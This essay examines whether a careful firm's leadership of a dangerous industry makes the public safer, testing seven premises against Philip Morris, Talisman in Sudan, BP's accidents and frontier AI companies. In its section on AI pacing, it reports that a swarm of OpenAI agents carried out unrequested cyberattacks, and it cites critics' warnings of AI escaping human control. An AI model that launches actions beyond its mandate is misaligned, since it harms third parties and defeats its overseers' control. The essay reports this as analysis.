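# Stewardship claims: the argument that a responsible firm should lead a dangerous industry

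## What a stewardship claim says and what it must show

Companies in dangerous industries often argue that the public is better off with them in the business than without them. Philip Morris International (PMI), which sells Marlboro cigarettes, made this argument in September 2017, after an open letter called on it to stop selling cigarettes immediately. In PMI's *Open Response to Letter of 14 September 2017* (2017), its chief executive, André Calantzopoulos, asked what public health would gain if PMI complied. PMI held about 15 percent of the world market, or roughly 150 million smokers. If its brands disappeared, he wrote, competitors "would quickly step in to meet demand" and people would still smoke. PMI planned to stay in the business and replace cigarettes with less harmful, smoke-free products.

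A stewardship claim is a firm's claim that the public is safer because it, rather than a less careful firm, holds a leading place in a dangerous industry. Here, "careful firm" means the firm making the claim, whether or not it is in fact more careful. Calantzopoulos came close to making such a claim. He wrote that others would fill the gap and that PMI had something better to offer, but left readers to infer that whoever filled the gap would not follow the same plan. A firm that makes the claim also admits that its industry is dangerous, since it would have no reason to make the claim if it thought its business harmless.

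"Someone else will do it anyway" is a thinner argument, because the speaker doesn't claim to be better than anyone else. PMI used it on its own in a January 2019 tweet. The public health researcher Simon Chapman took the tweet as the title of *if we stopped selling cigarettes tomorrow someone else would take our place* (2019), which compares the company to a drug dealer who tells the court that his competitors cut their heroin too. Tony Blair, then Britain's prime minister, made the same argument about arms exports in 2002. Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don’t do it somebody else will* quotes his remark and argues that even a moral theory concerned only with consequences cannot justify it.

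*The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2017) found that experimental subjects used this excuse only when no social norm marked the selfish choice as immoral. If the same is true outside the laboratory, the excuse should be most common in young industries, where people have not yet settled what counts as misconduct.

The argument that the product does more good than harm is also different, and it has no bearing on who should make the product. For example, if the benefits of oil outweigh the damage from spills, that is true whichever company drills for it.

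### The seven premises

Spelled out, the stewardship argument runs as follows.

1. The dangerous activity will continue without the firm.
2. The firm is more careful than whoever would take its place.
3. Its leading position raises others' standards.
4. Its product or presence replaces something worse.
5. Staying ahead does not add more danger than its care removes.
6. It will hold back when safety and position conflict.
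7. Being the more careful firm makes taking part permissible.

Premises 1 and 2 compare the careful firm with its successor. If the activity would stop without the firm, there would be no successor, so the comparison would not support the stewardship claim.

Premises 3 and 4 describe two separate ways the firm's care could benefit the public. The claim can survive if one of them is false, but probably not if both are. A firm might displace nobody and still do good through a standard-setting effect, meaning that its example, research or lobbying reduces the risk from other firms. Or it might leave its rivals' practices unchanged and do good by replacement, which happens when a less dangerous product or producer takes the place of a more dangerous one. Selling a safer product alongside the dangerous one doesn't count as replacement unless it displaces the dangerous one.

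One more strong competitor can speed up a dangerous technology, an effect called acceleration. Premise 5 requires subtracting the resulting harm from the good the firm does.

Premise 6 extends premise 2 into the future. Many firms are careful when it takes little sacrifice, but the claim requires the firm to stay careful when doing so loses it market share. Even a firm that stays careful may achieve less than it hopes. In the model of AI competition in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), restraint by one company reduces risk much less than a common rule for all companies.

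Premise 7 is a moral claim, and no accident record can establish it. Someone could grant the first six premises and still hold that certain things are wrong to build, however carefully. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares (posting as So8res, 2026) asks whether a company may rightly build something that could kill everyone because it expects its rivals to build it less safely. He says he has no confident answer, and is confident only that whoever takes on the job also takes on a duty to do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to require it.

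### Safer than what?

The claim that a careful firm makes its industry safer is a comparison with a counterfactual, what would have happened if the firm had stayed out or fallen behind, which nobody can observe. Someone deciding whether to take a job in a harmful industry faces the same problem, known as replaceability, which is the subject of MacAskill's *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013).

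In the debate about jobs, Kuhn points out in *Replaceability arguments are overblown* that some employers hire every qualified person they can find, so a person who joins one adds to its staff without taking anyone's place. This complication matters for firms because industries can also work either way. If one company gives up a quarter share in an oil concession, another can take it. But a software market has no fixed number of places, so a new company there may be an addition.

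Talisman Energy, a Canadian oil company described in *Oil and Politics* (Kobrin 2004), is a rare test of what happens when a firm leaves. From October 1998 to March 2003 it owned 25 percent of a consortium that pumped oil in Sudan during a civil war, alongside the national oil companies of China (40 percent), Malaysia (30 percent) and Sudan (5 percent). Activists accused Talisman of helping to pay for atrocities and pressed it to leave. Its chief executive, Jim Buckee, endorsed the view that "the appropriate moral response is to stay" and to use the company's resources to encourage peace and support local communities.

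Buckee's position has some merit. His partners were state companies with less to fear from Canadian churches and American pension funds. When Talisman gave in, it sold its share to a subsidiary of India's national oil company for about $771 million, and the sale did not close any wells. Premise 1 therefore looks about as strong in 2003 as it ever does.

The argument that the project would go on without Talisman looked much weaker in 1998, when the company entered, than when it left. Talisman got its stake by taking over Arakis Energy, a smaller Canadian firm that could not raise the $200 million or more it owed toward a $1.4 billion project. American sanctions had shut Arakis out of the US bond market and kept American oil companies from bidding. Kobrin judges Talisman's participation critical to the project's success, partly for its money but more for its technical skill. Sudan's oil revenue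 then rose from $61 million in 1999 to almost $600 million in 2001, and military spending rose steeply with it. Without Talisman, the Chinese and Malaysian partners might have found another investor within months, or the oil might have come years later. Either way, Talisman's own work helped make the argument stronger by the time it left. The same is true of any firm that helps to build an industry and later cites the industry's momentum, so a stewardship claim must specify when the firm's hypothetical absence begins.

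Talisman also tried to raise its partners' standards, which is premise 3. Human Rights Watch's *Talisman “Human Rights” and Development Efforts, 2000-2002* gives the company's account. In May 2000 Buckee and a colleague met the heads of the Chinese and Malaysian companies and Sudanese officials to urge a code of conduct, and Buckee asked ministers about the bombing of civilian targets. In December the consortium adopted a code. It mentioned human rights once and applied only to the consortium, not to the partners' operations elsewhere. The Malaysian company, Petronas, still had no code of its own when Human Rights Watch wrote, and the heavy bombing of civilian structures had continued. Talisman said its larger partners could outvote it. Human Rights Watch replied that Talisman was effectively the lead partner and ran operations on the ground.

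There might have been no code at all without Talisman, so the standard-setting effect was probably real, but it was very small. To judge premise 2, one would have to compare Talisman's conduct with its buyer's in the same oilfields, because the sale alone is not enough evidence.

How Talisman left Sudan bears on premise 6. The company had set no level of harm at which it would leave. Its shares had traded at a discount of 10 to 20 percent while it was there, and Buckee said that shareholders were tired of having to monitor events in Sudan.

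### Safer than its rivals, or a safer world

A firm can prove that it is safer than its rivals without showing that its leadership makes the world safer. Suppose two haulage firms each carry 100 loads of explosives through a town every year and have an accident on one load in 100, so the town averages two accidents a year. A third firm with half the accident rate then starts carrying another 100 loads a year. If the first two firms carry as much as before, the town now averages 2.5 accidents a year.

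The town's accidents fall to 1.5 a year if the newcomer wins those loads from the other two, and rise to 2.5 if the loads are new business. In both cases the newcomer can truthfully advertise that it is twice as safe as either of the others.

The rivals may also react. If the newcomer took its loads from them, they may drive faster to win the customers back. Once their accident rate has risen by half, the town is back at two accidents a year, no safer than before the newcomer arrived. If the loads were new business, the rivals may copy the newcomer's methods, but their accident rate has to fall by a quarter before the town is back to where it started. The advertisement stays true, or nearly true, in both cases, but it only compares firms with one another, while the town's residents care about the total number of accidents.

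This is also why a sincere firm can be wrong. Its managers know how much they spend on safety and how they mean to behave under pressure, which is evidence for premises 2 and 6. But premises 1, 3 and 5 are about what other firms do, or would have done, and the managers' good intentions are not evidence about that. The managers also have a strong interest in believing the stewardship claim, since it lets them keep the business. Even if they are honest, that interest can affect which of their guesses they check.

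Even if rivals adopt practices like the careful firm's, the firm may not be the cause. Competitors of the AI company Anthropic have published safety frameworks resembling its own, and CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a post mostly critical of the company, grants that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' practices. Dubach objects in *Two Anthropics* that the resemblance does not prove Anthropic caused it, because regulators pressing all the companies at once could have produced the same convergence. To tell the two explanations apart, it would help to know who acted first, and whether the others acted before or after a regulator did.

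### The cases and the companies

Older industries provide evidence on several of the premises. BP presented itself as a responsible oil company, and its accidents bear on premise 2. Nuclear operators inspect one another's plants, so they are a promising place to look for the spread of good standards that premise 3 requires. Filter and low-tar cigarettes test premise 4, as do PMI's smoke-free products. The test is whether smokers moved to something less dangerous or the industry just sold them an additional product. DuPont promised to stop making CFCs, the refrigerant and spray-can gases that damage the ozone layer, if the evidence showed harm. Its response as the evidence came in is a test of premise 6, and so are the costly safety promises that AI companies have made. Outside inspection of those companies matters for premises 2 and 6, because without it the public has only the firm's word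 on both. The AI race is the main test of premise 5, and premise 1 comes up in every case.

The AI companies that matter most here are the frontier companies, which build the most capable systems at a given time. Anthropic makes the Claude models. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company built itself around the fear that AI could end humanity and is now a public company worth $1 trillion. Anthropic hopes to start what it calls a "race to the top", in which competition pushes AI companies to match one another's safety practices. OpenAI makes ChatGPT. In its Charter, quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), it warns of "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, makes Gemini and describes its work as ensuring that "AI benefits everyone", a claim more about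 the product than about who should make it. Their competitors include xAI, which Elon Musk founded and which makes Grok; Meta, the owner of Facebook; and the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot.

In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI said that the leading American models were powerful enough to be dangerous, and called for regulation and independent testing before release. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic and OpenAI seek to shape how AI’s controlled* (2026) asked what they had to gain, and pointed to the coming elections and the companies' planned stock market listings. Some critics believe the warnings but object to what the companies do next. In Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the research and advocacy group and a coalition of scientists, legal scholars and technology leaders complain in a joint statement that Anthropic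 warns of AI that improves itself and escapes human control, "yet races to build it first". Anthropic and these critics agree that the technology is dangerous but disagree about premise 5.

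## How AI companies argue that a careful company should lead

Anthropic makes its stewardship claim in a document written mainly for its own AI to read. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values Anthropic wants Claude to have and explains why a company that thinks AI may be one of the most dangerous technologies in history is building it. Anthropic calls the decision "a calculated bet" and argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused companies at the frontier "than to cede that ground to developers less focused on safety". This argument combines premises 1 and 2 and takes premise 1 as given.

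Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), makes the case at more length in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He argues that the danger of AI varies with how developers act. Whether a terrorist can use a model to make a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards. Whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trains it, and on whether the developer will hold it back when something looks wrong. If so, it matters a great deal who the developers are. Amodei thinks that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might get there first. He founded Anthropic because he believed it could make the total risk from AI lower than it would be without the company. This claim makes the right comparison and concerns everyone's risk, so it goes well beyond saying that Anthropic is safer than its rivals.

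### Founded out of distrust

Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, made much the same argument before OpenAI existed. On 25 May 2015 he wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The email is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, and the online index Tech Emails lists it among the documents from Musk's lawsuit against Altman. A month later Altman proposed that a foundation should own the technology and that safety should be "a first-class requirement". Google already owned DeepMind, and in February 2016 Musk wrote that it would be really bad news if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

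Musk gave a more colourful account in court, testifying that OpenAI exists because Google's co-founder Larry Page called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over digital life (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). His testimony is weak evidence because he was seeking more than $150 billion from OpenAI and Microsoft, and OpenAI's lawyer told the jury that he had simply lost a power struggle. Altman's 2015 email is much better evidence, since he wrote it years before the dispute and now opposes Musk. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also reports pretrial evidence that the two men agreed in 2015 to build AI more safely than Google and Facebook.

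There is less evidence about Anthropic, founded in 2021. Its founding team included people who had led the training of GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says the company was founded because AI might matter as much as the industrial revolution and "we aren't confident it will go well". It does not mention distrust of OpenAI. People who leave a leading company to start a safety-focused one probably think the leader is not careful enough, but in Anthropic's case that is an inference from the founders' departure.

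Musk's own company, xAI, fits the pattern in part. Fortune (2023) reports that he launched it in July 2023, after expressing disgust with OpenAI's direction, and called it "definitely in competition" with OpenAI. OpenAI (2024) dates xAI's start to March. But xAI's declared goal was to "understand the true nature of the universe", which has nothing to do with being careful. Ilya Sutskever, another OpenAI co-founder, left to help found Safe Superintelligence in 2024. The company's name suggests dissatisfaction with how others were pursuing superintelligence, though that may not have been why he left. DeepMind does not fit at all. It was founded in 2010, when there was no obvious leader to distrust, and in the OpenAI emails it is the company that others feared.

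### How the race to the top should work

Amodei says the race to the top means showing that responsible practices are possible and using "market-like forces" to spread them, rather than hurrying to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. The race to the top is therefore mainly an argument for premise 3, the standard-setting effect.

In its earliest argument, made in 2023, Anthropic said that a major reason for its existence was the need to do safety research on frontier models. It argued that some of the most serious problems might appear only in systems near human level, that some safety methods work only on large models, and that researchers need to see how those methods hold up as models grow. It also expected that if future models turned out to be very dangerous, only work on large models would produce convincing evidence of it. Paid access to another company's models was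 not enough, in its view, because researchers need to retrain models and study their inner workings. In *The Checklist*, a 2024 essay, Anthropic's Sam Bowman wrote that staying close to the frontier was "perhaps our top priority" for the period before AI's highest-stakes dangers arrive, subject to safety constraints.

A company that does this research can publish its safety methods for rivals to use, but it is hard to separate the benefits to safety from the benefits to capability. In a January 2018 email to Musk, also in the *OpenAI Email Archives*, Andrej Karpathy, then at Tesla, wrote that a laboratory too small to compete with Google might make things worse by publishing, since Google could copy its advances and run them at a larger scale. Anthropic said in 2023 that it generally did not publish work aimed only at making models more capable. But some work improves both safety and capability.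 For example, training a model on people's ratings of its answers makes it better behaved and easier to sell, and Anthropic acknowledged that people in the field disagreed about whether this was "really" safety research.

The mechanism Amodei describes in most detail is recruitment. He says many people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice it is known for, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. After a few recruits have done so, he says, the other companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible, because AI companies compete hard for a small number of researchers. But Amodei doesn't name a practice that spread this way or a company that adopted one, and a company can become much more interested in a practice without adopting it. He adds that customers and the press sometimes have a similar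 effect.

Askell and colleagues write that commercial success also gives Anthropic more impact on "policy issues and industry norms". Amodei hopes that publishing detailed risk analyses will improve public oversight. A company with a leading product can tell legislators from experience what a safety rule costs, but it also has a large stake in which rules they choose.

Amodei admits that there is "a real tension" here. The race to the top works better for the leading company, which can pull the others upward with more force, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". In a footnote he says that it still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. He doesn't estimate how much influence Anthropic would lose by running second or third, and the case for leading rather than keeping up depends on that. If a close follower keeps most of the influence, it can have most of the effect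 on standards without setting the pace. The research argument doesn't require a lead either. *Core views* warned against leaving safety researchers with systems "far behind the frontier".

By September 2026, Amodei had concluded that investing in safety was no longer enough. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for pacing, or deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. His two reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out unrequested cyberattacks that summer. Anthropic would take the first step alone by admitting embedded evaluators, outside safety assessors with access like an employee's. Limits on speed would need agreement among companies in democratic countries, and some of that would need government support. So Amodei still hopes that Anthropic's example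 will spread safety practices, but he doesn't rely on it to make rivals slow down.

### Karnofsky's version

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, makes a more modest case. He acknowledges that being married to Anthropic's president gives him a conflict of interest. In a July 2025 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, he said that a competitive AI company can invent safety measures cheap enough for others to copy, and can put pressure on rivals by attracting staff through responsible behaviour. It can also tell the world what powerful models do, which is useful even if no rival changes anything. In his summary, Wiblin adds that such a company can try out policies that regulators might later impose on everyone.

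Karnofsky defends premise 1 more directly than Amodei does. He says too many AI companies don't believe in the risks or don't care about them, and would be delighted if Anthropic dropped out. He therefore finds it "really weird" to think of the AI race, as many people do, as a coordination problem in which every company would rather go slowly but is afraid of being overtaken. Even if everyone who shares his worries left the industry, he expects that progress would slow only slightly, because the other companies would take the investment and much of the talent. He would like slower progress, all else equal, but thinks such a departure would be bad on balance.

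If Karnofsky is right about the rivals, they are unlikely to join a race to the top. A company that doesn't believe in a danger will copy a safety measure if it takes little money or effort, or if staff, customers or governments make it hard to refuse. Competition for staff would put little pressure on such companies, because Karnofsky thinks they would recruit well among people who want to be at the frontier and win. His argument that rivals would race on without Anthropic is therefore also a reason to doubt that they would follow its example on demanding measures. He seems to accept this, since he stresses undemanding ones and says that AI risk cannot become low without government policy.

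Karnofsky's model is the campaign for cage-free eggs, in which campaigners funded by Open Philanthropy asked grocers and fast-food chains to pledge to buy only cage-free eggs. Companies pledged quickly, especially once several others had signed, and Karnofsky puts compliance at around 50 percent or more. This is decent evidence that companies watch one another and will adopt a cheap improvement under pressure. But the campaigners didn't need to be leading egg producers to apply that pressure. The comparison supports designing cheap safety measures and pressing companies to adopt them, and a company at the frontier may be better placed to design them. It does little to show that those who apply the pressure must also compete to build frontier AI.

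Anthropic's own experience casts doubt on the value of evidence from frontier models. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 named levels of AI capability that would require stricter safeguards, and the company hoped that reaching one would help persuade other companies and governments to act. When it announced the third version of the policy, Anthropic (2026) said that this had mostly not happened. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove that the risk was high either. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. More powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

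### Have rivals copied Anthropic?

The best-documented case of possible copying is the spread of safety frameworks. These are public documents in which a company names the dangerous capabilities it will test for and the safeguards it plans to use if a model has them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the first, and the company meant others to use it. Anthropic (2026) says its approach to managing risk should be "exportable". According to its review of the policy, the first version "did encourage" other companies to do the same, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted "broadly similar frameworks" within a few months.

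The dates weaken Dubach's objection that regulators could have caused the resemblance. Laws in California and New York and the European Union's code of practice now call for such frameworks, but they came later and drew on the voluntary ones, so they cannot explain the first few. But governments were already applying pressure. Britain asked the leading companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and at a second summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks. Karnofsky and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had also been promoting the idea in 2023. Anthropic's public evidence for its influence is that it went first and others soon followed. They may have copied it, but they could also have all been responding to the same people.

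Somewhat stronger evidence comes from outside the company. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by the research institute GovAI, count 11 other companies that have adopted frameworks and say that many modelled theirs on Anthropic's. General political pressure explains the frameworks' similar timing better than their similar design, although Anthropic and the others could all have drawn on METR's proposals. Internal records from OpenAI or Google DeepMind might settle the question, much as Altman's emails do for the founding of OpenAI.

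Even proof that other firms copied a framework would not establish premise 3, which requires the risk from those firms to fall, because a company can publish a framework and change little else. Anthropic's filters are a better example. These programs scan users' requests and the model's answers for material that could help someone make a biological weapon, and Anthropic says that some other companies have put similar filters in place. Filters act directly on a danger, so if rivals did copy Anthropic's, it is easier to believe that the risk fell.

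Rivals can also copy a company that retreats from its safety commitments. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause if it could not make its models safe enough, and Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use this as an excuse to weaken their own promises. They welcome another change, Anthropic's commitment to make a significant effort to match any rival's safeguard that is clearly more effective than its own. This commitment turns the race to the top into a rule for a company that has fallen behind on safety. It applies only where Anthropic can match the safeguard at comparable cost, so it too works best for cheap measures.

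### The symmetry problem

OpenAI planned to lead by example three years before Anthropic existed. In January 2018 Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, wrote to Musk that OpenAI's "biggest tool is the moral high ground". To keep it, he thought, OpenAI should put more effort into safety, advise governments, and keep the other companies "honest and open via leading by example". He added that OpenAI was not willing to destroy the world in a close race. His plan contained most of Anthropic's later argument for a race to the top. By 2023 Musk was disgusted enough with OpenAI to start a competitor, xAI. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that he told the court people could prevent AI from "killing us all" only by denying it to profit-seekers. He later acknowledged that xAI is a for-profit company.

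Several of these companies could satisfy premise 2 at once, even though they cannot all be the most careful. The premise only requires a firm to be more careful than whoever would take its place, and three careful companies could all truthfully say this about a reckless fourth. But when two companies each claim that the other is the less careful one, at least one of them is wrong, and they can't determine which from the fact that both are sincere.

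OpenAI's founders disagreed about what being careful means. Musk testified, according to Aaj News' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*, that he had wanted "the opposite of Google", meaning an open-source nonprofit. In January 2016 a correspondent warned him that giving the technology away might increase the danger. Sutskever replied that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building powerful AI, but that sharing everything was right for the time being and helped with recruitment. Anthropic treats holding back some research as part of being careful. A company that prizes openness and one that prizes secrecy can therefore each count as the more careful by its own standard.

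OpenAI's founders also came to suspect one another of what they had feared from Google. In September 2017 Sutskever and Brockman reminded Musk of his worry that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could create "an AGI dictatorship". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.) They wrote that they shared this worry, and that it was therefore a bad idea to give Musk enough control to become a dictator himself. In the same email they told Altman that they had not been able to fully trust his judgement.

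A company's stewardship claim is weak evidence that the company is careful, since a careless one has just as much reason to make it. Even if they were right about the leader's faults, founders who set out to provide a safer alternative have so far each added a competitor without replacing one. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all still build frontier models.

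## BP's claim to be the responsible oil company, tested against its safety record

BP was presenting itself as the responsible oil company before Anthropic, OpenAI or DeepMind existed, so there has been time to check whether it was more careful than its rivals, as premise 2 requires. Its reputation began with a speech on climate change that its chief executive, John Browne, gave at Stanford University on 19 May 1997. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Oil Executive Breaks With Industry*, the oil industry had long held that scientists had yet to prove a link between car emissions and global warming. In *Climate Change Speech*, Browne (1997) argued that the time to consider policy was when "the possibility cannot be discounted", and said BP had reached that point.

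Browne's argument was close to a stewardship claim. He expected oil companies to remain the world's main suppliers of energy for the foreseeable future, and disagreed with environmentalists who wanted to abandon oil and gas. He thought that since the industry would carry on, BP had to play "a positive and responsible part" in solving the problem. He also hoped that the emissions trading BP was helping to develop would "set a standard which will spread", which is premise 3.

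He did not say that BP was more careful than other oil companies, but its marketing soon suggested it. In 2000 the company rebranded itself as "bp: beyond petroleum" and adopted a green, white and yellow sunburst as its logo. Beder (2002), in *bp*, quotes the aim of becoming "the supermajor of choice for the environmentally-aware motorist". (The supermajors are the largest private oil companies.)

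### What BP changed

Browne acknowledged that BP's oil, gas and chemical operations released about 9 million tonnes of carbon a year, and that the total was about 95 million tonnes, or 1 percent of all emissions from human activity, when the fuel its customers burned was included. Most of what he promised concerned the operations, which produced only about a tenth of that total. BP would stop flaring, the burning of unwanted gas, except in emergencies, and in Norway it had already cut flaring to less than a fifth of its 1991 level. It was also spending $100 million to capture vapours at a Scottish oil terminal, though no law required it. Browne set no target for BP's total emissions in the speech, but said the company would measure them first and then develop targets.

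Browne's main promise about the product was to expand solar power. BP already had 10 percent of the world solar market, and he wanted to reach $1 billion in annual sales over the next decade. But he said of alternative energy, "That is not instead of oil and gas. It is additional." BP was therefore not offering to replace oil and gas, the benefit described in premise 4, although motorists may have understood "beyond petroleum" as a promise to do so.

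Twenty years after the rebranding, BP was still overwhelmingly an oil and gas company. Argus Media reported in August 2020 that BP planned to raise low-carbon investment tenfold to around $5 billion a year, which implies that it was then spending about $0.5 billion. That was roughly 4 percent of its $12 billion capital budget for 2020, though the share may have been higher at some point between the rebranding and 2020.

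The best case for BP is that Browne told the truth about climate change when his industry did not want to hear it. In *A fractured future*, Browne (2013) recalls other chief executives asking whether he had "lost the plot", and the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main lobby, accusing BP of "leaving the church". Some environmental groups called BP's position greenwash. A company that wanted only a better image could have found an easier way. Some rivals, including Shell, later took a similar line. BP may have made that easier for them, although governments were also preparing for the Kyoto climate conference in December 1997 and pressing every oil company to act.

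### Texas City, Prudhoe Bay and Deepwater Horizon

In the year it rebranded, BP had three serious accidents within two weeks at its Grangemouth complex in Scotland: a power failure, a burst steam main and a fire. British safety inspectors concluded that BP's policies "set high expectations" that it did not consistently meet. BP officials wrote afterwards that health, safety and the environment had been "unofficially sacrificed to cost reductions". In October of that year, Browne told staff that the company would learn from Grangemouth.

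BP's worst refinery accident happened on 23 March 2005 in Texas City, Texas. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007) found that operators restarting a unit that raises the octane of petrol had left a drain valve closed for more than three hours while liquid flowed into a tower. The liquid should have been about six and a half feet deep. A faulty gauge showed less than nine feet and falling when the true level had reached 158 feet. The tower overflowed into a blowdown drum, an old type of vessel that vented straight into the air, and about 7,600 gallons of flammable liquid shot out in under two minutes. A pickup truck idling nearby ignited the vapour. The explosion injured 180 people and killed 15 who were in or near work trailers, the closest of which stood 121 feet from the drum.

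The board traced the accident to decisions by managers and executives. Shortly after BP merged with Amoco, the refinery's previous owner, BP's chief executive ordered a 25 percent cut in fixed spending at all its refineries. Texas City then cut the number of control-room operators for that part of the plant from two to one. Cost also discouraged managers from replacing the blowdown drum with a flare, which would have prevented the disaster or made it much smaller. From 2002, BP's London headquarters received warnings about the refinery from the company's own audits, and the refinery's safety plan for 2005 listed as a key risk that "Texas City kills someone in the next 12-18 months". Executives had challenged the refineries to cut another 25 percent for 2005.

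In BP's defence, it inherited a bad refinery from Amoco, which had begun the cost-cutting. Over 30 years, 23 workers had died there under the two owners. But by 2005 BP had run the refinery for about six years and knew what was wrong with it.

Maintenance spending at Texas City rose in 2004, but the board found that most of the increase went on meeting environmental requirements and dealing with accidents and breakdowns that had already happened. This bears directly on BP's green reputation, because it shows that a refinery can spend more on the environment while the risk of an explosion grows. It doesn't prove that Browne's climate programme took money from safety, since the law required the environmental spending.

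In March 2006 BP's pipelines at Prudhoe Bay leaked 212,252 gallons of oil, the largest spill recorded on Alaska's North Slope. The leak went unnoticed for up to five days. *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the national commission's report on the Deepwater Horizon spill, says that BP had maintained and inspected the pipes poorly.

On 20 April 2010 the Macondo well blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and releasing more than four million barrels of oil. BP operated the well and had overall responsibility, but it shared the blame with two contractors. Halliburton supplied cement that had repeatedly failed the company's own laboratory tests. Transocean ran the rig, and its crew did not monitor the well adequately. The commission found that people at the three companies made a series of decisions that saved time and money without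 fully appreciating the risks. In a passage quoted in Oil Change International's *A Failure of Management*, it traced most of the mistakes to "a single overarching failure—a failure of management". It thought the whole industry needed reform and proposed a body modelled on the one through which American nuclear operators inspect one another.

### Why good injury figures hid the danger

In its sustainability review for 2009, published shortly before the blowout, BP reported that injury rates and spills had fallen by about 75 percent since 1999. The fall in injuries seems to have been real, but injury rates don't measure how well a company prevents major accidents like the blowout.

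After Texas City, at the Chemical Safety Board's urging, BP set up and paid for an independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state. *The Report of the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel* (Baker, Bowman and colleagues, 2007) distinguishes personal safety from process safety. Personal safety measures, such as handrails and driving rules, help prevent slips, falls and vehicle accidents, which usually hurt one worker at a time. Process safety means preventing leaks, fires and explosions by keeping dangerous materials and energy under control. It depends on such things as sound pipes, working alarms, and engineers who check what could go wrong before a design or procedure changes.

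The panel found that BP had "mistakenly interpreted" its falling injury rates as a sign that process safety was acceptable too. It reported significant process safety problems at all five of BP's American refineries, although Cherry Point in Washington state had a very open and trusting culture. Browne had told his Stanford audience, when talking about carbon, that "what gets measured gets managed". This was also true of safety at BP, where managers measured and rewarded low injury rates and achieved them.

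Injury rates are a poor guide to the risk of an explosion. The National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council's *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012) describes the causes of large accidents as "mostly unrelated" to the factors that occupational safety programmes target. Counting explosions doesn't help much either, because they are rare. Suppose a badly run refinery has a one-in-20 chance of a major explosion each year. It has a better than even chance of going 13 years without one, and its record over that time would look the same as that of a refinery ten times safer. To tell the two apart, someone has to look at the equipment, the overdue repairs and the near misses.

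BP made a similar mistake before the Deepwater Horizon blowout, five years after Texas City. Chemical Safety Board investigators told a 2012 hearing that BP and Transocean had both concentrated on worker injury rates and neglected the wider dangers of drilling. Insurance Journal (2012) reported that one of the investigators, Cheryl MacKenzie, saw an "eerie resemblance" to Texas City.

An independent expert who monitored BP's American refineries after the Baker report found significant improvements every year, but much work still to do at the end of 2009. After Deepwater Horizon, a new chief executive created a safety division with the power to intervene in BP's operations anywhere in the world, according to a company statement published by ProPublica reporter Lustgarten. BP now publishes a count of its more serious process safety events, 38 in 2024 and 39 in 2023, which is much more useful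 than an injury rate. But it has still had fatal process accidents. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Investigation Digest* (2025), which marked 20 years since Texas City, cites a later fatal fire at the BP-Husky refinery in Toledo, Ohio.

### Was BP worse than other oil companies?

A terrible accident does not by itself disprove premise 2, since the other companies might have been as bad or worse. The best data for a comparison come from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American workplace safety regulator, which began a national programme of refinery inspections in June 2007. The Center for Public Integrity, an investigative news organisation, obtained the results up to February 2010 and those of a parallel inspection at Texas City. OSHA calls a violation willful if the employer intentionally disregarded workers' safety or was plainly indifferent to it.

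| Company | Alleged violations | Of which willful |
|---|---|---|
| BP (Texas City and Toledo) | 862 | 829 |
| Sunoco | 127 | 8 |
| ConocoPhillips | 119 | 4 |
| Citgo | 101 | 2 |

BP accounted for 829 of the 851 willful violations that OSHA alleged against all refiners. The real gap between BP and the other refiners was probably smaller. OSHA spent months at Texas City in 2009 checking whether BP had complied with a settlement it signed after the explosion, and it charged many violations there separately for each instance. The national programme examined only one or two units at each refinery, according to a former Chemical Safety Board investigator. BP also contested the penalties.

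Even so, the reason for the charges counts heavily against BP's claim. Four years after 15 people had died, OSHA counted 270 failures to carry out what BP had promised in the settlement. BP agreed to pay $50.6 million for them and had corrected them all by July 2012. The blowdown drum is also evidence against the claim, since the head of the Chemical Safety Board told the Senate that many companies around the world had long since got rid of such equipment.

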